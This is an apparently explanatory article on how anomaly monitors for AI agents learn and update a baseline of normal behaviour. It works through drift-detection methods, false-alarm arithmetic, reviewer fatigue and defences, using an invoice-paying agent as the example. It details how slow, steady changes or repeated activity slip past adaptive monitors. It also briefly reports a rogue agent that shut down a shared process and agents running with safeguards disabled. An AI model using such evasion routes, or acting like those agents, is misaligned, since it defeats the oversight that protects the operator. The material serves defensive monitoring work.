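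A single day at 160 could also trigger a cut, so the designer might require at least five days in the newer part. One day at 160 and four at 100 average 112, and that difference of 12 is within the limit of 14. Five days at 160 produce a difference of 60, which exceeds the limit.

ADWIN therefore changes the baseline as soon as it detects a change, whatever the cause. An operator who wants a person to decide can have ADWIN raise an alarm and keep the old window until someone has reviewed the alarm. Wette and Heinrichs use ADWIN to signal when to retrain the conventional models that they compare with their own.

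They also point out that retraining after a detected change takes a lot of resources and may miss gradual changes. Their alternative, OML-AD, predicts the next value and treats a large prediction error as an anomaly. It then adjusts the prediction model slightly after each observation. If the model is just a running average b, the adjustment is b ← b + α(x − b), where x is the new observation and α sets the step size. Suppose the average is 100 calls a day and α = 0.1. One day of 160 calls moves the average to 106, and ten days at 100 bring it back to about 102. Ten days at 160 would instead move it from 100 to about 139. The average largely recovers from a brief oddity and follows a lasting change, but the update never classifies a change as one or the other.

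### Conformal test martingales

The methods so far work on counts or prediction errors. A *conformal test martingale* works with any anomaly score, because it accumulates conformal p-values. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each session, bets on whether its p-value will be low or high. If the sessions are exchangeable and ties between scores are broken at random, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier ones were, so the bettor can't expect to make money. If the bettor gets rich, the sessions probably aren't exchangeable.

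In their version, a session with p-value p multiplies the stake by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on low values, 1 for a bet on high values and 0 for no bet. The average of this factor over all values of p is 1, so the game is fair. A bet on low values turns a stake of 1 into 1.495 when p = 0.005. Twelve such sessions in a row take it past 100. A p-value of 0.3 is unremarkable on its own, but 26 of them in a row also take the stake past 100. No single session can multiply the stake by more than 1.5, however bizarre it is, which is why one-off oddities have little effect.

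Suppose a bettor's stake starts at 1 and the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100. In a fair game, the expected stake can't exceed 1, however the bettor decides when to stop. If the bettor stops on reaching 100, the expected stake is at least 100 times the chance of reaching it, because the stake never goes below zero. That chance is therefore at most 1%. In general, the probability of ever reaching c times the starting stake is at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality.

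This limit covers the monitor's whole lifetime. By contrast, a monitor that flags every session with p ≤ 0.005 is 99% likely to raise at least one false alarm in 1,000 independent normal sessions. However, the martingale may be slow to detect a real change. A bettor who bets on low values throughout 100 ordinary sessions will typically have about 1% of the stake left, and must first win back that loss once a real change occurs. Prinster and colleagues therefore spread the stake over all three bets and move it between them as the p-values come in.

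They also use a procedure that adds up the winnings from every possible starting point, so a long quiet period doesn't delay the alarm as much. Its guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will probably come eventually, but with a limit of c, the first one comes after at least c observations on average.

The monitor ranks each session against all earlier ones, including those since deployment, to keep the p-values independent. New behaviour therefore joins the reference group whether or not anyone has approved it. After a lasting change, the new sessions gradually stop ranking as unusual because the group contains more sessions like them, so the martingale has to reach its alarm threshold before that happens. Because the martingale tests only for exchangeability, it will also eventually raise an alarm about a harmless new supplier if the effect is large enough.

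### WATCH

Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to avoid alarms about some harmless changes. They developed it for models that predict an outcome from inputs, such as a patient's risk of sepsis from age and test results. The anomaly score is typically the size of the prediction error. They call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift, as when a hospital starts to see more young adults. If the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, they call it concept shift, which could happen when a new microbe is unusually dangerous to children.

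WATCH adapts to a covariate shift by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose 800 of 1,000 reference invoices were small and 200 were large, but half of the new invoices are large. Each small reference invoice then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each large one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 5 small and 95 large reference invoices score at least as high as a new invoice, its unweighted p-value is about 0.10. Its weighted p-value is about (5 × 0.625 + 95 × 2.5)/1,000 = 0.24, so the invoice looks less suspicious now that large invoices are more common.

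WATCH runs two martingales side by side. The first uses only the inputs. When its value passes a set level, WATCH starts to estimate the weights, using a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. The second, the weighted martingale, uses both inputs and outcomes and determines whether WATCH raises an alarm.

In a hypothetical version for the invoice agent, X could be the features of an invoice and Y the number of calls the agent makes to process it. WATCH would then interpret the two martingales like this:

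| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | WATCH's diagnosis | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No alarm | Mild covariate shift | More large invoices of a familiar kind |
| Rises | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift | Invoices unlike any in the old data |
| Stays low | Alarm | Concept shift | The agent needs twice as many calls for the same invoices |

The diagnosis depends on several assumptions. Someone has to observe Y for each case soon enough to be useful, which is easy when Y is a count of calls but hard when Y is whether a payment was legitimate. The observations before the shift must be independent draws from one distribution, and those after it must be independent draws from one new distribution. The relationship between X and Y must stay the same, and WATCH must estimate the weights correctly. An alarm means that at least one of these assumptions is false, so a poor estimate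 of the weights can raise an alarm even though nothing harmful has happened. If the inputs and the relationship both change, for instance because an acquisition and a model upgrade happen in the same week, both martingales may respond, in which case WATCH will diagnose an extreme covariate shift. If the input martingale doesn't respond, the inputs may still have shifted slightly.

The theory also requires that each new observation depend at most on which values came before, not on their order, a condition Prinster and colleagues added in a correction. Independent observations always meet this condition, but observations of an agent that carries notes from one session to the next might not. After adaptation begins, WATCH compares all new observations with one fixed reference group to save computation. The p-values are then not strictly independent, so the 1% limit may hold only approximately.

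Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on several datasets but left AI agents to future work. In American medical-spending data, they changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases without making predictions less reliable. Unlike the ordinary martingale, WATCH raised no needless alarms. In an image-recognition test, WATCH tolerated mild and moderate brightness changes but raised an alarm when the change was severe and only 30% of the images were clean.

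When the researchers introduced concept shifts, the weighted martingale took an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect them, depending on the dataset. A rival test that tracks prediction failures directly, with the same false-alarm limit, took 537 to 803. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as the weighted one, so the benefit of the weights was fewer needless alarms.

In these experiments, "harmful" means that the model's predictions got worse. In the hypothetical version, forged invoices that resemble genuine ones would be at most a mild covariate shift, and WATCH would adapt to them without raising an alarm. But if the company told the agent to check every supplier twice, the extra calls would be a concept shift, and WATCH would raise an alarm.

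### AnDri

Park and colleagues' method, AnDri, stores several normal patterns and tracks which ones are currently active, so it could keep separate patterns for the invoice agent's ordinary and month-end days. It was designed for time series and compares the shapes of short stretches of data, such as a day's traffic.

AnDri learns the patterns by grouping similar stretches of data that are close together in time. This lets it recognise a pattern that is common for a few weeks but rare over the year, such as heavy summer rain. Each pattern gets a distance limit, equal to the average distance of its members from it plus three standard deviations. It also gets a minimum frequency, based on how often it appeared in its own period. A pattern is active if recent data match it at least that often.

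AnDri's anomaly score is the distance to the nearest active pattern. A 200-call day in the middle of the month would therefore get a high score if the month-end pattern was inactive, even though AnDri has stored that pattern. If no pattern is active, AnDri assigns the highest possible score and searches the recent data for a new group. A group that is large enough and different enough from the stored patterns becomes a new normal pattern. Otherwise, the data stay anomalous.

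The first stretch of data after a legitimate change usually gets a high anomaly score because the right pattern isn't active yet. AnDri can reduce these false alarms by delaying classification until more data arrive. The operator would have to decide whether the agent should keep making payments in the meantime.

Park and colleagues compared AnDri with six other methods that process data as they arrive. On the four datasets with a single measurement, AnDri had the highest AUROC each time:

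| Data | AnDri | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Road traffic | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Servers and traffic | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Air temperature | 0.96 | 0.75 |

On two datasets that record many measurements at once, AnDri came second on one (0.89 against 0.91) and tied for first on the other (0.69). During periods of drift in the single-measurement data, it caught about as many anomalies as SAND, a method that regroups the data in batches, with false-alarm rates 76% lower on average. Grouping by time seems to matter a great deal. In the version of AnDri that sees the whole series in advance, replacing this with ordinary grouping cut the AUROC on road traffic data from 0.86 to 0.53.

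A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful flags. Park and colleagues also report the best F1 score any threshold could achieve, and AnDri's was only 0.29 for rainfall and 0.27 for air temperature. An operator who has to choose the threshold in advance can't expect to do better.

The minimum group size, 1% of the data by default, determines how much an oddity must repeat before AnDri treats it as normal. When the researchers lowered it, performance fell at the wetter of two weather stations because AnDri accepted short bursts of abnormal rain as normal. Raising it makes AnDri more likely to flag brief but legitimate patterns. For the invoice agent, a low setting would help a thief who kept up the same kind of activity, because AnDri would store that activity as a normal pattern once it formed a large enough group.

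### DyMETER

*Catching Every Ripple* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes DyMETER, which can adapt to a single observation without waiting for a group to form. DyMETER uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Training on historical data makes the autoencoder reconstruct familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. A second network estimates *concept uncertainty*, a measure of how little the historical data reveal about the new input. If the uncertainty is above a set level, a third network adjusts the autoencoder for that input before DyMETER scores it.

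High uncertainty is thus a sign of drift, and a high reconstruction error is a sign of an anomaly. A lone oddity can have both, however. DyMETER combines them in the score

A = R × exp(λU(r − R)),

where R is the reconstruction error, U is the uncertainty, r is a reference error and λ sets how much the uncertainty matters. With r = 1 and λ = 0.6, an error of 2 scores 2 if there is no uncertainty, but only 1.57 if U = 0.4. Zhu and colleagues intend this to avoid penalising normal data from an unfamiliar region. On an agent it would also give a discount to a hijacked session that does something new. (Uncertainty raises the score of small errors, so it can also expose an anomaly that the autoencoder reconstructs too well.)

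DyMETER also moves its flagging threshold. It sets the threshold mainly from recent scores it has already classified as normal, adjusts it using uncertain scores near the boundary, and starts over when it detects drift. If its uncertainty stays high for long enough, it retrains on recent data.

Zhu and colleagues tested DyMETER on 23 datasets, 19 of them from real sources such as computer logs, medical signals and network intrusions. Four came from sensors that recorded flying insects at different temperatures, so the researchers knew when the drift happened. DyMETER's AUROC on these four was between 0.756 and 0.842. It outperformed all 18 competing methods on three of them, but MStream, a simpler method, did better on the fourth, with an AUROC of 0.788.

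Full retraining brought little benefit in one experiment. The researchers split one of the insect datasets into five consecutive parts. A version retrained on each new part averaged 0.796, while a version trained only on the first part, which then adapted to each input, averaged 0.795. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that both depend on the historical data being reasonably representative.

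No experiment compares DyMETER with AnDri directly, but Park and colleagues tested METER, DyMETER's predecessor, and it scored below AnDri on all six of their datasets. On their selection from a public collection of server and traffic data, METER had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Zhu and colleagues tested METER on two other series from the same collection and got 0.84 and 0.91. Because the results vary so much between series, they are not a good guide to how these methods would perform on the traces of an AI agent, which neither team tested.

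Zhu and colleagues give the example of a bank that monitors card payments. The shift from everyday spending to holiday shopping is a normal change, but fraud among the holiday purchases is still an anomaly. DyMETER can catch the fraud if the adjusted autoencoder still reconstructs it badly. A thief who buys what holiday shoppers buy, in the same amounts and at the same shops, would produce a low reconstruction error and go unnoticed.

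## What goes wrong when a monitor flags, and when it updates?

A monitor that can't always tell an acquisition from a fraud will sometimes flag acceptable work and sometimes add harmful work to its model of normal. False alarms are easier to count than bad updates because each one reaches a reviewer.

### How often is a flag right?

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 harmful sessions and misses 10. But 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions is about 1,000, so reviewers receive about 1,090 flags, and only about 8% of these are right. If H is a harmful session and F is a flag, Bayes' rule gives

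P(H | F) = P(F | H) P(H) / [P(F | H) P(H) + P(F | not H) P(not H)]

= (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.083.

Assuming that a 0.1% false-alarm rate makes 99.9% of flags correct is the *base-rate fallacy*, because it ignores how rare harmful sessions are. Even catching all 100 harmful sessions would barely help, since only 100 of 1,100 flags, or 9%, would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. The rate of roughly 3% in TraceAegis's best test would produce about 30,000 false flags here.

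Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site whose machines write a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms are false. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, about 98% are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how security teams handle alerts, still lists the base rate as a main cause of their overload.

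The result depends heavily on the assumed number of harmful sessions, and also on what the monitor scores. If 1 session in 100 were harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, the same monitor would produce 9,000 correct flags and 990 false ones, making about 90% of its flags correct. If it scores each tool call separately and the average session has 20 calls, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per call produces about 20,000 false flags.

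### Flags on working agents

In October 2026 Snowflake, a cloud data company, published the results of a review of 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in internal data:

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all the unresolved cases were real, only 8% of the flags would be right. Snowflake does not present these figures as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions, and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. A review of flagged sessions also can't show how many harmful ones the detector missed.

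More importantly, Snowflake's detector looks for cyber misuse, not unusual activity. The harmless sessions it flagged included defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, which use many of the same techniques as an attack. A learned baseline would probably make different mistakes. It might pass a security team's permission checks because the team runs them every day, but flag the invoice agent's first call to a currency converter.

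In another account of the detector, Snowflake says that information about people's duties reduced false alarms. It ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job was to test the company's defences by attacking them. The detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but it issued no alerts after checking what each person had permission to test. On about 12,000 sessions by ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One case involved a rogue agent that had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were doing development work that looked like a network scan. Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36.

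The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports on a review of customers' alerts from ordinary security software that looks for signs of intrusion. Of about 73,000 alerts set off by AI tools and agents, 94.1% were noise, 5.8% were genuine risks such as an agent running with its safeguards disabled, and 0.02% were real attacks. Coding agents open command shells, read stored passwords and download packages for legitimate work, and intruders do the same things. The number of alerts set off by AI tools and agents rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

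### What reviewers can cope with

In November 2026, Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, released a survey of 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. In it, 46% of security professionals said they were "not at all effective" at establishing normal behaviour for AI agents (the news site IT Brew gives 43.6% for those who had difficulty defining it). Yet 87% of security teams claimed to have behavioural baselining mostly or comprehensively in operation, which suggests that many have a programme that doesn't work well for agents.

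According to Help Net Security, the respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines. Just over half said their organisations typically needed at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish investigating and fixing it. That figure covers all behavioural anomalies, including those that don't involve agents. The survey covers what security staff believe about their own organisations and doesn't measure false-alarm rates. The vendor also has a commercial interest in the subject.

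Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports even longer times from a survey by a second vendor, Trellix. The 600 heads of security surveyed said it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Most count AI agents as insiders, and 79% said AI makes these incidents slower and more complicated to investigate.

If the million sessions in the earlier example were one month's work, and each of the 1,090 flags took four hours, reviewers would need 4,360 hours, which is full-time work for about 27 people. But dismissing a false alarm should take less time than repairing real damage. At 15 minutes per flag, two people could do the work.

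Reviewers who work through flag after flag also become less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards for a coding agent, one that asks a person to approve five actions a day and another that asks for five hundred. Each request uses some of the reviewer's attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one without really checking it. The paper's results come from modelling, not experiments on people. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection either, so he relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false, a much lower share than the 92% in the example above.

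Because of this fatigue, a more sensitive monitor can lead reviewers to catch less harm. Suppose a strict threshold produces 20 flags a day, which cover 80% of harmful sessions, and reviewers recognise 95% of the harmful sessions they see. Together they catch 76% of harmful sessions. A looser threshold covers 90% but produces 200 flags a day, and the tired reviewers recognise only half of the harmful sessions they see, so the total falls to 45%. These numbers are invented, but real warnings do get lost this way. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes AI agents to help sort security alerts, cites the breach of the retailer Target, where staff overlooked relevant security alerts among many others.

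A false alarm does more harm if it also stops the agent. If the monitor pauses every flagged session until someone has reviewed it, and each review takes four hours, the 1,000 false alarms add up to 4,000 hours of waiting. A pause can also cause errors. The invoice agent may have entered a payment but not yet marked the invoice as paid, and if it restarts the task after the pause, it may pay twice. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that more than 80% of the 1,600 technology and security leaders surveyed by Rubrik, a vendor, said agents already take more work to oversee manually than they save.

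*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that investigating every flag is costly, but ignoring flags makes the detector useless. The operator may therefore be tempted to add whatever keeps causing alarms to the baseline.

### When the baseline follows a jump

Suppose the invoice agent's monitor keeps the same moving average of daily calls as in the OML-AD example, here written m, and updates it at the end of each day with that day's count x:

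m(t) = 0.9 m(t−1) + 0.1 x(t).

The monitor raises an alarm when the day's count is more than 30 calls from the average at the start of the day. Ignore day-to-day variation, and suppose the agent has always made 100 calls a day but now makes 160. The gap shrinks by a tenth each day:

| Day | Calls | Baseline at start of day | Gap | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 100.0 | 60.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 160 | 106.0 | 54.0 | Yes |
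| 3 | 160 | 111.4 | 48.6 | Yes |
| 7 | 160 | 128.1 | 31.9 | Yes |
| 8 | 160 | 131.3 | 28.7 | No |

The monitor raises seven alarms and then stops, whether the developer installed a new model that checks each invoice more carefully or a fault is making the agent repeat its work. A reviewer who first looks at the case on day 8 may take the lack of new alarms as a sign that the fault has gone away.

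Once the monitor has updated its baseline to include a fault, it flags the repair as an anomaly. If someone fixes the agent after 30 days, the baseline has reached about 157 calls, so a return to 100 sets off another seven alarms.

Even a one-day jump can cause a miss. If a jump to 160 calls raises the baseline to 106 and the agent makes 133 calls the next day, the gap is 27 and the monitor raises no alarm, although 133 calls would have triggered one the day before. Carter and Streilein (2012), in *Probabilistic reasoning for streaming anomaly detection*, describe moving averages as volatile after such brief, abrupt changes.

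A gated update avoids these problems because it keeps flagged days out of the model of normal. *Real-time Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Data Streams* (2022) explains that removing outliers stops them from skewing the remaining data. With a gate, though, the alarm sounds every day for as long as the agent makes 160 calls. That is useful if the cause is a fault that still needs repair. If the cause is an upgrade, the monitor is now useless for this count, because an alarm that is always on can't signal anything new.

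*TrackShield* (2026), a defence for software that tracks objects in video, uses the same moving-average formula but adds a gate. A video frame updates the baseline only if its anomaly score is within the threshold and no admission cap applies. When enough frames exceed the threshold, TrackShield switches to a separate response for sustained anomalies, so a long disturbance gets more attention instead of becoming part of the baseline. This makes sense where attacks are expected, but the invoice agent's company also has to allow for legitimate changes such as acquisitions.

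Gating can also make the baseline too narrow. Suppose the monitor flags days more than two standard deviations from the average and regularly recalculates the standard deviation from the days it accepted. Each recalculation leaves out the busiest and quietest days, so the standard deviation shrinks and the monitor excludes more days. If the true standard deviation is 10 and the counts are normally distributed, the estimate settles at about 7.3. The share of ordinary days that the monitor flags rises from about 5% to about 15%, even though the agent hasn't changed. The effect is tiny with a threshold of three standard deviations.

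### When the baseline follows a slow rise

Now suppose the agent's calls increase by two a day, from 100 to 102, 104 and so on. Each day the gap g between the count and the adaptive baseline loses a tenth of its size and gains two calls:

g(t+1) = 0.9 g(t) + 2.

Each day the gap gains two calls and loses a tenth of its size, so it levels off at 2/0.1 = 20. It never reaches 30, so the adaptive baseline never raises an alarm. On day 30 the agent makes 160 calls, which caused seven alarms when the increase was sudden. A baseline frozen at 100 raises an alarm on day 16, when the count reaches 132.

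A gate makes no difference here because no day exceeds the threshold. The gated monitor updates on every day, just as the ungated one does. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) calls a moving average a lagging indicator, and in this case the baseline always lags by the same tolerable amount.

The operator can change how much weight the baseline gives each new day. In general, if that weight is α, a steady rise of r calls a day produces a gap that settles at r/α. The baseline therefore never raises an alarm about a rise of 30α calls a day or less:

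| Weight of each new day | Alarms after a jump to 160 | Fastest steady rise that never sets off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 9 calls a day |
| 0.1 | 7 | 3 calls a day |
| 0.02 | 35 | 0.6 calls a day |
| 0 (frozen) | One every day | None |

A low weight catches slower rises, but it also prolongs the alarms after a legitimate jump. No value of α is good at both.

Real counts vary, so the adaptive baseline detects somewhat more than the table suggests. If daily counts have a standard deviation of 10, a gap of 20 leaves a margin of only about one standard deviation before an alarm, and the rise of two calls a day would set one off on roughly one day in six. A rise of half a call a day would still be very hard to notice, because it would cause an alarm only about once every four months, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as chance. Within a year, that rise would add more than 180 calls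 to the daily count.

All of this can happen by accident, but deliberately tampered data can also shift an adaptive baseline. The same defences help in both cases.

### Limiting the influence of each observation

The simplest defence is to cap how far one day can move the baseline. Suppose that when the invoice monitor updates, it treats any difference of more than ten calls as exactly ten. With α = 0.1, no day can move the baseline by more than one call. After a jump to 160, the alarm sounds for 30 days instead of seven, which gives someone much longer to investigate. The cap also lets the monitor detect the slow rise of two calls a day. Once the gap passes ten calls, the baseline rises by only one call a day, so the gap keeps growing and an alarm sounds on day 27. The fastest rise that can go undetected drops from three calls a day to one.

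Carter and Streilein's method, the probabilistic exponentially weighted moving average (PEWMA), gives less weight to observations that the current baseline makes unlikely. *Using a Neural Network to Detect Anomalies given an N-gram Profile* (2021) sets out the formula, in which a new observation has the weight

1 − h(1 − βP).

Here h is the weight of past data, P is the probability assigned to the observation (in practice, the height of the standard normal curve at its z-score), and β controls how much P affects the weighting. With h = 0.95 and β = 0.5, a day close to the average gets a weight of about 0.24, while a day of 160 calls gets 0.05 and moves the baseline by only three calls. The baseline recovers quickly from a single odd day, so a large anomaly is less likely to hide a smaller one that follows it.

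But the weight never falls below 0.05, so PEWMA still absorbs a lasting jump into the baseline, only more slowly. In this example, it raises 14 alarms before the alarms stop. It doesn't delay the absorption of a slow rise, because each day is only slightly above the baseline and so gets a high weight.

An operator can also limit how much of the data comes from any one source. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a monitor of web traffic whose model of normal was the average of recent requests. They proved that a party that supplies only a limited share of the data can move the average only a limited distance, however long it tries. They calculated that a 5% limit would have protected the monitor against all 20 types of web attack in their study. They did not study AI agents. For the invoice agent, each supplier could count as a source,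 but a company with only four suppliers couldn't limit each to 5%.

A very long memory also reduces the influence of each observation. If the invoice monitor weighted every recorded day equally and already had 1,000 days, one new day would hardly change the average. But after a legitimate jump to 160 calls, its alarms would continue for another 1,000 days. Kloft and Laskov studied averages over a limited period because an unlimited memory adjusts poorly to real change.

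### Reviewing updates before they take effect

If a reviewer checks the first day of 160 calls and learns that the company has bought a competitor, they can set the baseline to 160 at once, so there is one alarm instead of seven, or instead of one every day. If they find a fault, they can leave the baseline at 100 while someone repairs the agent. The reviewer needs to know about the business or have someone to ask. A security officer at Abnormal AI told IT Brew that each agent should have an owner who is responsible for its baseline.

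A monitor can hold new data in a separate store until the review is complete. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data for a period such as 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. If that rate is too high, the monitor stops updating. In their tests on web requests, the original model flagged about 0.1% of harmless requests, and 0.5% was a reasonable limit for the false-alarm rate.

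The invoice monitor could run a similar check on stored days that someone has already approved. After seven days of 160 calls, the proposed new baseline is about 131. The approved days had 100 calls, so the new baseline would flag them all, and the monitor should reject the update. It would also reject the update after a genuine acquisition, because the approved days would no longer represent the agent's work. The check can detect a large shift in the baseline, but a person still has to decide whether to accept it.

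Reviewers can't always classify a session straight away. Snowflake's reviewers can ask for more context instead of calling a session harmful or harmless, and they did so in 26 of the 610 cases. A sensible policy would keep such sessions out of the baseline until someone has resolved them. Snowflake also requires a written reason for every decision and doesn't let later entries overwrite earlier ones. Keeping the same kind of record for baseline updates would let an operator find and remove an observation that turned out to be harmful.

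These reviews take up the same limited attention as flags. If the invoice agent's owner has to approve every day's data, they may soon start approving it without looking, and the monitor will in effect add everything to its model of normal. It would be better to ask about each change instead of each day, but the slow rise never produces an alarm, so nothing would prompt anyone to ask about it.

### Keeping a frozen reference

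To catch slow changes, the operator can keep an adaptive baseline and a frozen copy of an earlier one that someone has approved. The monitor checks each day's behaviour against the adaptive baseline and regularly compares that baseline with the frozen copy. If the two differ too much, a person reviews the whole change.

This comparison can be more sensitive than checking each day's count against the frozen baseline, because averaging smooths out most of the daily variation. If the counts have a standard deviation of 10, the adaptive baseline, a moving average with α = 0.1, has one of only about 2.3. The operator could then set a limit of 10 calls on the distance between the two baselines, which random variation would seldom exceed. If calls rise steadily by two a day with no other variation, the adaptive baseline passes 110 on day 12, which triggers an alarm. Checking each day's count against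 the frozen baseline with a limit of 30 triggers one four days later.

After the review, the operator either approves the current baseline as the new reference or investigates further. A person has to make this decision each time, because if the reference updated automatically every month, a slow rise could stay within the limit each month and continue indefinitely. Comparing behaviour with the reference will not reveal harmful behaviour that was already part of it.

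### Which mistake is easier to undo?

A reviewer can usually correct a false alarm by letting the session continue. If the agent was paying a supplier, the supplier gets its money a few hours late. The delay may still have lasting effects if the agent misses a deadline or leaves a task half finished. Reviewers who have learned to ignore the monitor may also take a long time to trust it again.

A baseline that has absorbed a fault is also easy to correct if the operator has kept earlier versions. Restoring the old average of 100 takes one step and avoids the seven false alarms that would follow the repair. The agent's actions in the meantime are much harder to undo. If the fault makes the agent pay some invoices twice, the duplicate payments continue after the alarms stop on day 8, and restoring the baseline will not recover the money.

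In the Rubrik survey, 88% of respondents said they couldn't roll back what their agents had done without disrupting their systems. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点* reports on a survey of more than 380 organisations by Salt Security, another vendor. Only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that had started to behave unexpectedly, and more than 60% needed hours or days of manual work to find out what an agent had done the day before.

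The relative harm of the two mistakes depends on what the agent can do. If the invoice agent only prepares payments for a clerk to release, the company can delete the wrong ones, and frequent interruptions may do more harm than an occasional bad draft. If the agent sends the money itself, delaying a legitimate payment by a few hours will usually do much less harm than a month of transfers to a thief.

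## Which rules for updating have been tested, and how did they do?

We can calculate how an update rule responds to a clean jump or a steady rise in an agent's calls. Real behaviour changes less neatly, so several research teams have compared rules on recorded data, mostly from human computer users, networks and servers rather than AI agents.

### Eight computer users

In *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification*, Lane and Brodley (1998) compared update rules on records of the commands typed by eight UNIX users. They wanted a monitor that would recognise an account's owner and flag anyone else who used the account.

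The monitor divides the history into overlapping sequences of ten tokens, where a token is roughly a command or one of its options. It stores past sequences in a profile, which is its model of normal. To score a new sequence, the monitor compares it position by position with each stored one, giving extra credit for adjacent matches, and takes the highest similarity. These scores are noisy, so the monitor averages them over 80 sequences. It judges the behaviour normal if the average lies between a lower and an upper limit.

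Each profile started with 1,000 tokens that the researchers assumed to be free of intruders. They set the first limits so that about 2% of the owner's activity would fall outside them. From then on, the update rule determined which sequences joined the profile and where the limits went. Nobody labelled the data, so Lane and Brodley never let the monitor store a sequence it had judged abnormal. Every rule that adds anything to the profile is therefore a gated update:

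| Rule | Sequences added to the profile | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | None | Stay where they started |
| Full history | All that the monitor judges normal | Recalculated from the whole profile |
| Recent window | All that the monitor judges normal | Recalculated from the latest 1,000 tokens |
| Trend | All that the monitor judges normal | Shifted by the measured trend |
| Uncertain cases | Mostly those close to the lower limit | Recalculated from the whole profile |
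| Falling similarity | Those judged normal while similarity is falling | Recalculated from the whole profile |

The trend rule fits a straight line to the similarity scores of recent behaviour that the monitor classified as normal. It then adds the line's slope to both limits at every step. If the owner's commands are slowly becoming less like the profile, both limits move down by the same amount.

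To simulate an intruder, the researchers took between 1,000 and 15,000 tokens of one person's commands and appended 1,000 tokens from one of the other seven people. The acceptance rate is the share of the owner's activity that the monitor judged normal, so the rest is false alarms. The detection rate is the share of the intruder's activity that it flagged. For user 1, the results after 15,000 tokens were:

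| Rule | Acceptance of user 1 | Detection of user 2 | Detection of user 4 | Detection of user 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 80.9% | 6.9% | 55.1% | 21.5% |
| Recent window | 51.3% | 96.3% | 79.4% | 97.7% |
| Trend | 84.2% | 17.0% | 66.8% | 95.3% |

With the full history, the limits were far apart because they had to cover everything user 1 had ever done, so user 2's commands fell well within them. The window set much tighter limits, which caught almost all of user 2's commands but also flagged nearly half of user 1's, despite a target false-alarm rate of 2%. Lane and Brodley explain that a window reflects a user's past behaviour and doesn't show where it is heading. The trend rule did better than the full history on every measure, but it still missed 83% of user 2's activity.

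Results varied so much between users that Lane and Brodley considered averages misleading and instead reported how often one rule beat another. The trend rule matched or beat the full history in about 70% of cases on both acceptance and detection. The window beat the trend rule in 68% of detection tests but lost to it in 81% of acceptance tests, so an operator who chooses the window over the trend rule can usually expect fewer misses but more false alarms.

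### How a gated update narrows the model of normal

The rules that store only some of the accepted sequences had opposite effects on two of the users. In these results, also after 15,000 tokens, user 4 plays the intruder on both accounts:

| Rule | Acceptance of user 5 | Detection on user 5's account | Acceptance of user 2 | Detection on user 2's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 80.8% | 50.1% | 82.9% | 96.1% |
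| Uncertain cases | 62.9% | 67.5% | 94.9% | 34.2% |
| Falling similarity | 57.9% | 73.1% | 96.5% | 26.2% |

For user 5, both updating rules raised more false alarms than a profile that never changed. When a person takes up a new kind of work, the new commands resemble nothing in the profile, so the monitor flags them and the gate keeps them out of the profile. The monitor continues to update on the old kind of work, which narrows its limits, and even more of the new work falls outside them. A frozen profile doesn't incorporate the new work either, but its limits don't narrow. The narrower limits also improved detection, because the intruder's commands were more likely to fall outside them.

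Lane and Brodley attribute the problem more to selecting which behaviour to learn from than to either selection rule. All the rules rely on the current model to determine what is valid, so they never add behaviour that falls outside it. The rule that favours uncertain cases did slightly better for user 5 because it accepts a wider range of behaviour.

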